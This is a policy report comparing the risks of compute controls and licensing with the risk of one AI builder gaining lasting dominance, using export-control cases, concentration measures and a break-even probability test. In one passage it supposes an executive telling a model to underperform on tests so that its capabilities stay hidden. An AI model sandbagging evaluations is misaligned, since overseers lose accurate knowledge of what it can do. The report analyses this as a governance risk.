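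On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a government-approved list. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

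The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from the labs. Anthropic's commitments mostly concern safety testing, and some extend work it was already doing with the government. But Anthropic made them while its best models were subject to the government's approval. A government that sees new models early and chooses who gets them next also becomes one of their first users, in addition to having the power to refuse.

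### A licence in practice

Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in an October article for Lawfare (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). He gives his reasons more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the system arose from several steps. An executive order of 2 June set out plans for a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with the government before release, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The order to Anthropic came ten days later. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after the administration agreed.

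Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. He can't know OpenAI's motives, but Kessler's testimony supports the wider argument. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary scheme backed by that threat works much like a licence. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the scheme involuntary licensing. The government reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it, so a lab it turned away might have no public standard to appeal to.

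Secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access to the best models before an election, or delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

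The government could probably have done all this without any compute controls. Its order restricted a model rather than chips, under a 2018 statute that covers many kinds of technology. The chip controls may have helped by giving the bureau practice in writing such letters to technology companies. Just Security expects that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit system if there had been no export law to use. But the request to OpenAI needed no legal authority, only the company's belief that refusing would hurt it.

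The order is still evidence of how officials might use stronger compute controls. It also left much of Anthropic's advantage intact, because it didn't stop the company's American employees from using the models for research. Howard feared a similar result from licensing, in which the public loses access to a model that some insiders keep. Requiring a licence for large training runs would avoid this problem, because officials could stop a model before anyone had it. But a wrongful refusal might then attract much less attention, because the public would have no product to miss.

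Defenders can reply that the restriction lasted less than three weeks. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Anthropic received it, a customer sued on 23 June, and competing models stayed on sale throughout. Rozenshtein also noted that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle. But the courts did little to end the restriction. The customer, Legion LegalTech, dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge in that case decided whether the order was lawful, so the department could send another letter like it.

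### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the regulator

Export controls make the decisions of a small agency worth billions of dollars to chip companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an annual enforcement budget of $122 million. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware after 2023, nearly 40 times that budget, including more than 136,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026).

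American officials suspect that some of these chips went to China, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. As of 1 December no charges were public, and most of what is known about the investigation came from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Commerce investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the investigators by email that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. They declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official said Kessler told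 them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and might taint the case. This account comes from a *New York Times* report summarised in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026).

YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reports that Teter also called Kessler. Some weeks later, someone at the department told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The department has not said who gave this instruction. YAC News cautions that the order of events doesn't show that the call caused the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision. Nvidia says Teter wanted to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced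 the investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case. This is weak evidence of capture, because prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside so that two investigations don't interfere, and Megaspeed risks more from a criminal investigation than a regulator's fine.

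The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is more troubling. American companies need a licence to sell technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce held up Megaspeed's listing for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed for it. Megaspeed was still not on the list on 10 November 2026, the day after the *Times* report (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026). The department added Megaspeed and six affiliates on 23 November (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026).

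Nvidia's influence is only one possible explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. S&P Global cites CSIS figures showing that by July the bureau had added no one to the list since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008. A general freeze could have delayed the listing even if Nvidia had never contacted anyone. The delay may still have mattered, because a listing applies to every American seller. YAC News cites trade records of Megaspeed's purchases through February 2026, eight months after Nvidia reportedly stopped selling to it.

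Without chip controls, Nvidia would have had no reason to discuss Megaspeed with BIS, and Chinese companies could have bought the chips openly. The controls therefore create the opportunity for this kind of influence. Nvidia's market power, however, comes from developers' demand for its chips, and the company would decide who got them first under any export law or none.

If Nvidia did weaken enforcement, it helped spread compute to China. Capture of a limit on leading labs would more likely concentrate compute. Suppose two American labs would each use 60 units of compute for training, and a cap limits them both to 40. If one of them persuades the regulator to exempt it, it has 60 units against its competitor's 40. The two would have had equal compute without a cap, or with one that the regulator enforced honestly. The labs with the most to gain from an exemption would also be among the richest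 companies in the country, and the regulator would depend on them for much of its information.

### How much gets past the controls

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is not far below OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, although the smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

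Nanos and colleagues support the estimate partly with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of the gap has innocent explanations, because the two governments record the origin and destination of goods differently, and the category includes ordinary servers that companies may legally sell to China. But some of the machines averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues put the trade that looks like AI hardware at $11 billion or more in 2026. Unlike the trade statistics, much of the evidence for the 1.5 gigawatts is private.

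Megaspeed can account for only a small part of this. If each of its 136,000 chips drew as much power as an H100, they would use about 170 megawatts, or 11% of the estimated total. Newer chips draw more, so the share could be somewhat higher. Even if all of them went to China, which nobody has established, most of the restricted chips there must have arrived through other companies.

Smuggling makes controls on rivals less effective, but it also reduces the concentration that those controls cause. Without controls, China would have obtained more chips than smugglers can supply, and more cheaply, so smuggling only partly restores the distribution that trade would have produced. It probably favours buyers who can pay extra and have little to fear from American law. Evading a cap on the most advanced labs would have a worse effect, because if most labs obeyed and one didn't, the cap would put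 that lab ahead.

Publicity has had some effect. By early December, according to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. The November rule on overseas data centres must also have contributed. These steps came too late to recover the chips already in China.

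### Gatekeepers that build their own models

Google designs AI chips, rents them to other companies and runs its own lab, Google DeepMind. One of its chip customers, Anthropic, competes with DeepMind. Google has invested in Anthropic, as has Amazon, Anthropic's other main compute supplier. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI. The Center for American Progress counts Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies developing their own frontier models, so even Nvidia, the largest chip designer, competes with some of its customers.

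A gatekeeper with its own lab gains more by refusing compute to others than one without. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of compute. Its own lab uses 40 and a competing lab rents 60. If the company moves 20 units from the competitor to its own lab, its lab goes from 20 units behind to 20 ahead. A cloud company with no lab could harm the tenant just as much by taking back 20 units, but it would only gain chips to rent to somebody else.

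Suppliers' stakes in other labs complicate these incentives. If Google cut off Anthropic, it would lose rent and damage its own investment, so it has a good reason to keep supplying Anthropic as long as AI is an ordinary business. That reason weakens if Google believes DeepMind is close to transformative AI, because being first might then be worth far more than the rent and the shares combined. An investment can also help a supplier learn more about the lab's plans.

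Amazon's part in the June order shows another kind of influence. Its researchers found the flaw in Fable 5, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm this and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith. It had reason to want Anthropic to succeed, and a responsible partner should report a security flaw. But a supplier less friendly to its customer could also report a flaw to the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now helping Anthropic draft a common scale for judging how serious such flaws are. If governments adopt it, companies that supply and compete with AI labs will have helped decide when a model is too dangerous to sell.

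Compute controls didn't create these arrangements. Google was designing its own AI chips years before the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, and cloud companies invested in labs because they wanted large customers. These companies would probably hold the same positions today without any controls. But some controls could strengthen those positions. A duty to vet customers would give cloud companies a respectable reason to turn a competitor away, and the November rule already favours American cloud providers. Other rules could weaken them, for example by forbidding a cloud company to favour its own lab when chips are scarce.

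Competition protects against a hostile supplier more than courts or publicity have. Anthropic rents from several suppliers, including its competitor xAI, and sells its models through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. If one supplier turned hostile, the others would have a commercial reason to take its place, although a chip shortage could slow the change. This protection is strongest while renting out chips is more profitable than using them. A supplier that expected to build transformative AI within months might decide to keep its chips, and so might its competitors. Rules for cloud customers would not prevent this, but a cap on large training runs could, provided it applied to the chips that Google keeps for itself.

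## How to compare the two cases

Defenders of gatekeeping fear that nobody could stop the first builder, while critics fear the same of the gatekeeper. Each side can name ways the other's world might go wrong, so listing dangers doesn't settle the dispute. Settling it requires applying the same measures to both worlds and then asking how likely each is to end in lasting dominance.

The choice of measures depends on how power is defined. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". This definition includes the power to refuse as well as to build.

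### Four measures of concentration

Four measures cover most of what the two sides disagree about:

- the largest holder's share of frontier compute, meaning the compute available for making and running the most capable models
- the effective number of holders, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI
- the smallest group of people who could act unchecked
- the time needed to undo the arrangement

Suppose four labs hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of frontier compute. The squares of these shares add up to 2,850, and dividing 10,000 by that sum gives about 3.5 effective holders. In one future, nobody controls access to compute and the largest lab's share grows. In another, a licensing office caps the largest lab's compute and the other labs' shares grow. All the entries below are invented.

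| | Starting point | Leader pulls away | Cap run by a licensing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four labs (%) | 40/25/20/15 | 55/25/15/5 | 30/25/25/20 |
| Largest holder's share | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| Effective number of holders | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Smallest group able to act unchecked | Heads of two labs | Head of one lab | Head of the office |
| Time needed to undo | 1 year | Perhaps never | 3 years |

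The cap produces the least concentrated world as measured by shares, but this measure omits the office's power to stop the labs. The office builds nothing, so its share is zero and it adds nothing to the index. Yet if no court or legislature can overrule the head of the office, one person can stop all four labs. If a court and a second agency also had to agree to each refusal, the smallest group able to stop the labs would grow from one person to three institutions, while the shares and the effective number stayed the same.

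The two measures based on shares can also rank the same cases differently. If one lab has 45% of the compute and eleven others have 5% each, there are 4.3 effective holders. If three labs have 34%, 33% and 33%, there are 3.0. Someone who fears one lab getting far ahead would prefer the case with three labs, while someone who fears a few labs acting together would prefer the case with twelve.

The answer depends on whether the analyst counts firms or countries, and also on where the analyst draws the boundary. Akimitsu cites research finding that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally.

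The choice of what to count matters just as much. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map ties between AI organisations, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships. They calculated an effective number of 18.4 for the 740 companies in their compute and hardware network. This figure makes the chip supply chain look far less concentrated than it is, because they counted reported relationships instead of chips or sales. They think shares of revenue would probably show more concentration.

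Their map also shows that counting ties can miss a gatekeeper. Google has the most ties, and TSMC isn't among the top fifteen organisations. But TSMC ranks first on a score that uses the direction of each tie to measure how far upstream a supplier is. A company that sells an essential part to a few large customers may be able to stop all of them despite having few ties.

Ownership links between companies also make concentration harder to measure. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Rishabh and Shreeti, finds that many of the largest AI firms are expanding into several layers of the supply chain, so shares measured one layer at a time understate their reach. Cen and colleagues record that even ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in 2025 and got about 11% of the company. They also trace a loop in which Microsoft invested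 in the Emirati company G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as independent holders therefore overstates how separate they are.

The smallest group able to act unchecked is the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on what happens inside each lab. Four equal labs count as four effective holders whether thousands of employees can use the best models or only four chief executives can. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as AI takes over AI research, since human researchers would no longer need the best models for their work. An executive might also hide how good a model was by telling it to do badly on tests. Outsiders could then believe that many people shared a capability that only one person had.

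The time needed to undo an arrangement includes both the time to end it and the time those it excluded need to recover. A legislature might repeal a licensing law in six months, but a lab that had gone without new chips for two years might need another two to catch up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation soon goes out of date and developers have to keep buying. A long refusal to supply chips therefore does more lasting damage than a short one, even if the lab keeps the chips it already has.

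Governments could get much better data on shares of compute without gaining a veto over anyone. The same paper suggests a registry of advanced chips that would at first need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. But Ansari repeats a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, so even a registry would give officials a little power.

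### A break-even test

The four measures describe a world at one moment, so when comparing policies it also helps to ask how likely each is to end in lasting dominance.

Let q be the chance that a first builder gains lasting dominance without compute controls, and r the chance with them. Let g be the chance that, if no first builder becomes dominant, someone uses the controls to gain dominance. For example, an official might threaten to cut off compute to every lab that refused to help him stay in office permanently. If he instead picked one lab as the winner and it became dominant, that outcome would count towards r.

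The total risk with controls is r + (1 − r)g. Gatekeeping therefore concentrates power less only if

r + (1 − r)g < q, or equivalently g < (q − r) / (1 − r)

If q = 0.30 and r = 0.15 (illustrative values, not estimates), a first builder becomes dominant in 300 of 1,000 possible futures without controls and in 150 of 1,000 with them. For controls to lower the overall chance of dominance, the gate must become the means of dominance in fewer than 150 of the other 850 futures, so g must be below 150/850, or about 0.18.

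| Chance without controls (q) | Chance with controls (r) | g must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 or more | No value is low enough |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

In the last two rows, controls halve the risk from a first builder. Someone who puts that risk at 60% can accept a large risk from the gate, while someone who puts it at 10% can accept hardly any. Two people who agree on how well a licence would work and how often officials would abuse it can therefore still disagree about whether to have one.

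Controls on rivals can fail the test even if every official is honest. Suppose that without controls China has a 12% chance of lasting dominance and an American lab or the American government has an 18% chance, for a total of 30%. Export controls cut China's chance to 4% but raise the American chance to 22%. The total falls only to 26%, so the controls pass only if g is below about 0.05. If the American chance rose to 27% instead, the total would be 31%, and lasting dominance would be more likely than without controls.

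Stricter controls usually lower r and raise g together. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. With q still at 0.30, invented numbers for three controls might look like this:

| Control | r | g | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
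| Cap with courts able to overrule the regulator | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Worldwide licence under one authority | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The worldwide licence does the most to stop a first builder, but it still has the highest total. An argument that compute controls would prevent dominance is therefore incomplete unless it also accounts for what those controls would let the gatekeeper do.

### Different baselines and time horizons

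The value of q depends on what the controls are compared with. Suppose a control has r = 0.15 and g = 0.10, which gives a total risk of about 24%. If a world with no rules at all has a 40% chance of lasting dominance, the control reduces the risk. But if liability, disclosure rules and competition law would lower that chance to 20% without any compute controls, choosing the control instead would increase the risk.

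A comparison with today's controls must include the risk from the gatekeeping powers officials already have. Suppose a first builder has a 25% chance of dominance under present policy, and there is a 4% chance that, failing this, officials turn their existing powers into lasting dominance. The total risk is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 0.28, and a new licence is an improvement if it brings the total below that. Critics who leave out the existing powers compare the licence with 0.25 instead, which makes it look worse than it is. If the licence cut r, the first builder's chance of dominance, to 0.15, the total would be below 0.28 for any g, the chance that officials gain lasting dominance if the builder does not, below about 0.15.

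How long a control lasts affects the comparison because the two dangers may arrive at different speeds. Suppose the danger from a first builder falls almost entirely within the next few years, and a compute gate halves it from 30% to 15%. If the gate has a 2% chance each year of becoming the means of dominance, the cumulative chance, g, is about 0.10 after five years and 0.18 after ten. The total risk is then 23% for a gate that ends after five years and just over 30% for one that lasts ten. A gate that lasts longer than about nine and a half years makes the total risk higher than it would be with no gate.

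A long horizon also weakens the case for controls that only delay a first builder. If q and r are 0.30 and 0.15 over ten years but 0.32 and 0.28 over twenty, the limit on g falls from 0.18 to about 0.06. Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect this for abilities with a natural ceiling, since a developer with less compute eventually reaches the ceiling too. They also note that frontier developers can keep raising spending only if their revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. If it doesn't, the gap in compute may shrink without any controls, which would lower q.

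Delay can still be valuable if people use the time. A five-year delay might lower the risk permanently if legislators used it to write rules for military AI, but would only postpone the risk if nobody acted. Controls that start late may leave r almost as high as q, because in Sytsma's model, restrictions on a leader seldom work once AI is speeding up its own development.

### What forecasts can supply

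Nobody has measured q, r or g, but expert surveys ask about related quantities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, first if governments and companies continued as they were, and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For power centralisation, the estimate stayed above 10% even with those efforts.

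This is a with-and-without comparison, but it can't go directly into the formula. The experts' category included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and more than $100 billion of damage could count as a catastrophe. That much harm could occur without anyone gaining lasting dominance. The survey also didn't separate harm the efforts failed to prevent from harm they caused, which is the difference between r and g.

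The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 5% chance that at least five of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. This forecast concerns politics more directly than a damage estimate does, but several authoritarian states can coexist without any of them dominating the others.

Experts disagree about the baseline. Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026 (*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). About 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens of states and other organisations would. Few chose a position near the middle. Among those aged 65 and over, 32% expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49.

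About 43% also thought that a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have had nuclear treaties in mind, which limit how many states are allowed nuclear weapons. The result fits the critics' fear about gatekeeping. But the question was about who could build frontier AI, and a treaty could reduce the number of builders while stopping any of them from becoming dominant.

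With inputs this uncertain, the test is more useful for showing what a conclusion depends on than for reaching one. Someone who thinks q is between 0.20 and 0.40, and that controls would halve it, should accept the controls if g is below about 0.11 and reject them if g is above 0.25. Between those values, the answer depends on q, so more argument about how officials behave won't settle it.

### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

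Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) works through a similar problem without assigning probabilities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The study, which Forethought calls a rough research note, considers how merging Western countries' AGI projects into one would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

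A merger would end racing between Western companies, but the gain might be small, because regulation could slow that race without a merger and competition sometimes improves safety by leading companies to examine one another's products. A merger could ease or worsen a race with China. Pooling compute might give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow down at the dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and politicians who had created it to beat China might refuse to let it pause.

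Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and no Western competitor would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have worse tools. It would also work more closely with the US government, because the president and other officials could give one project more attention than they could give each of five.

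There are again arguments on both sides about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps sooner, and if it were large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. The government could also secure several projects, or require them to secure themselves.

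Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but guesses that it is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. It says this guess could be wrong if good security is possible only in a single project, or if regulators would fail to restrain a race among several. The answer also depends on how much weight a reader gives other dangers. The researchers put the risk of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentration to reduce it.

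Forethought's most useful claim for judging gatekeeping is that the number of projects matters less than whether each arrangement is a good or bad version. A single project could be an unaccountable monopoly, or it could let many companies adapt and sell its models under strong oversight. Several projects could be regulated carefully or badly. The good versions of both depend on a competent US government, so they are likely to be possible in the same circumstances. Comparing well-run licensing with a badly regulated market, or the reverse, would therefore mostly show the effect of government competence.

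Forethought's conclusion against centralising AI development does not rule out gatekeeping. The single project it considers would build AI itself, while a licensing office may only be able to refuse permission. Forethought also suggests a possible improvement to a world with many projects: they might need approval from a central body, which this report would call a gatekeeper, before training much more capable models. This would be a way to stop them from cutting corners on safety.

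Part of Forethought's reasoning still applies to a licensing office. The study warns that one project's promises to sell access or respect limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to break. A licensing office has no competitors either, so only courts, legislators or public pressure can hold it to a promise to treat every lab equally. The argument about the president's limited attention is weaker here, because a common licence would make it easier for one government to influence several labs at once.

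### Severity

The break-even test treats dominance by a first builder and dominance through the gate as equally bad. A person who disagrees can multiply g by a weight, s, which changes the condition to r + (1 − r)gs < q. With q at 0.30 and r at 0.15, the limit on g rises from 0.18 to 0.35 if dominance through the gate is half as bad (s = 0.5), and falls to 0.09 if it is twice as bad (s = 2).

There are two reasons to choose a weight below one. A gatekeeper without advanced AI of its own still depends on people who can refuse to obey, while a first builder might not. Hadshar points out that a first builder that became the only world power would have no foreign enemies to bring it down.

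But a gatekeeper that gained lasting dominance would probably use it to obtain advanced AI, and the difference might then disappear. The gatekeeper's reach might matter more than how it began. Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders controlled only one state, other states might prevent them from making their rule permanent. A national licence might leave several outside states able to resist, while a worldwide one could leave none.

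A gatekeeper can also do a lot of harm without becoming dominant, for example by favouring a political ally or keeping a lab out of business for a year. If such abuses have a 50% chance of happening and are a twentieth as bad as lasting dominance, they add 0.025 to the expected harm from controls, which lowers the limit on g from 0.18 to about 0.15. The estimate for the world without controls should also include lesser abuses, because a powerful lab could overcharge its customers or cut off a competitor without ruling anybody.

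Hadshar expects extreme concentration to be very harmful even under a well-meaning ruler, because fewer values would shape the future and nobody could correct the ruler's moral mistakes. She also describes possible benefits, since a sole developer would have no competitors pressing it to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help make biological weapons. She thinks regulation, international agreements and better safety methods could reduce the same dangers without a dictatorship. The possible benefits are still a reason not to assume that the less concentrated world is better.

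### Options that may beat both

A control can pass the break-even test and still be a bad choice, because the real alternative may be better than doing nothing. Suppose a world without controls has a 30% chance of lasting dominance, and a gate with r = 0.15 and g = 0.10 lowers the total to about 24%. If competition law and wider access could lower it to 22%, they would be the better choice. The gate would need a g below about 0.08 to improve on them, compared with about 0.18 to improve on having no controls.

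Competition law is the most familiar alternative. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) covers enforcement, merger control, advocacy and possible new regulation. In the four-lab example, a merger between the labs with 20% and 15% would leave the largest share at 40% but cut the effective number of holders from 3.5 to 2.9. A regulator could block the merger without gaining any power over training runs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says that vertical integration and circular financing may increase concentration in AI infrastructure and models. Merger control could cover some of those deals too.

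According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), American officials in the New Deal era used antitrust law to stop private companies from gaining almost sovereign control over essential infrastructure, as well as to keep markets efficient. Preventing such control fits AI better than a concern with prices does, because a lab might sell its services cheaply while becoming dangerously powerful.

Competition law has trouble restraining a lab that pulls ahead through its own discoveries, just as it can do little about ASML's monopoly. A company whose AI speeds up its research hasn't bought a competitor and may not have broken any rule. By the time a court found that it had abused its position, its lead might be too large to reverse.

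Rules on shared access deal with that lead more directly. Forethought suggests making the leading lab sell cheap online access to models nearly as good as its best one. The lab could also have to sell competitors the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, competitors could buy a model about a year behind. If AI research sped up until effective compute grew tenfold a month, they could buy one about a month behind, whereas a fixed nine-month delay would not adjust to the faster progress.

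Selling weights spreads power more durably than selling online access, because the lab can withdraw access, but the buyer still needs chips to run the weights. Someone would also have to check how much effective compute went into the leader's best model, even if it kept that model secret. The inspectors would learn a lot about the lab, so this alternative also has a g, though probably a smaller one than a veto would have.

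Governments can also widen access by supplying compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the United States and Europe now have large public programmes, but that their users are far from governing them. A ministry that decides which researchers get computing time is a small gatekeeper, even if the time is free. Hadshar also favours building data centres in democracies outside the United States. More than 65% of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that a compute coalition of poorer countries would spread frontier capabilities.

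A similar share thought a major release of open weights would do so. Chinese open-weight models already drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer refuse people access to the model, so officials can't take over that power. Open models do less to stop a leading developer that keeps its best model to itself, because the models everyone else can download may be several months old.

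They also can't be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous. Fogelson and colleagues explain that the effect of having many capable models depends on the threat. If one badly behaved model could cause a catastrophe, every extra copy adds to the danger, but if many well-behaved models can defend against a few bad ones, spreading them may make people safer. The four measures and the break-even test leave this out because they measure only concentration.

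A joint project among allies would concentrate more power but divide control over it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares a private project, a national one and an American-led allied one on seven properties. It ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. Adding up the ranks would be misleading, because the allied project's other advantages depend on it happening. If allies had only a one-in-five chance of agreeing to it, the expected effect of pursuing it would depend mostly on what governments did after the talks failed.

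Some of these options work better with a gate than without one. A regulator could let a lab exceed a compute threshold only if it sold the weights of an earlier model to its competitors. Labs would have to share capabilities to avoid being refused, and the competitors would be better able to notice if the regulator favoured someone. If this lowered r from 0.15 to 0.12 and g from 0.10 to 0.06, the total risk would fall from about 24% to 17%. The condition would instead raise the risk if the regulator could also choose who was allowed to buy.
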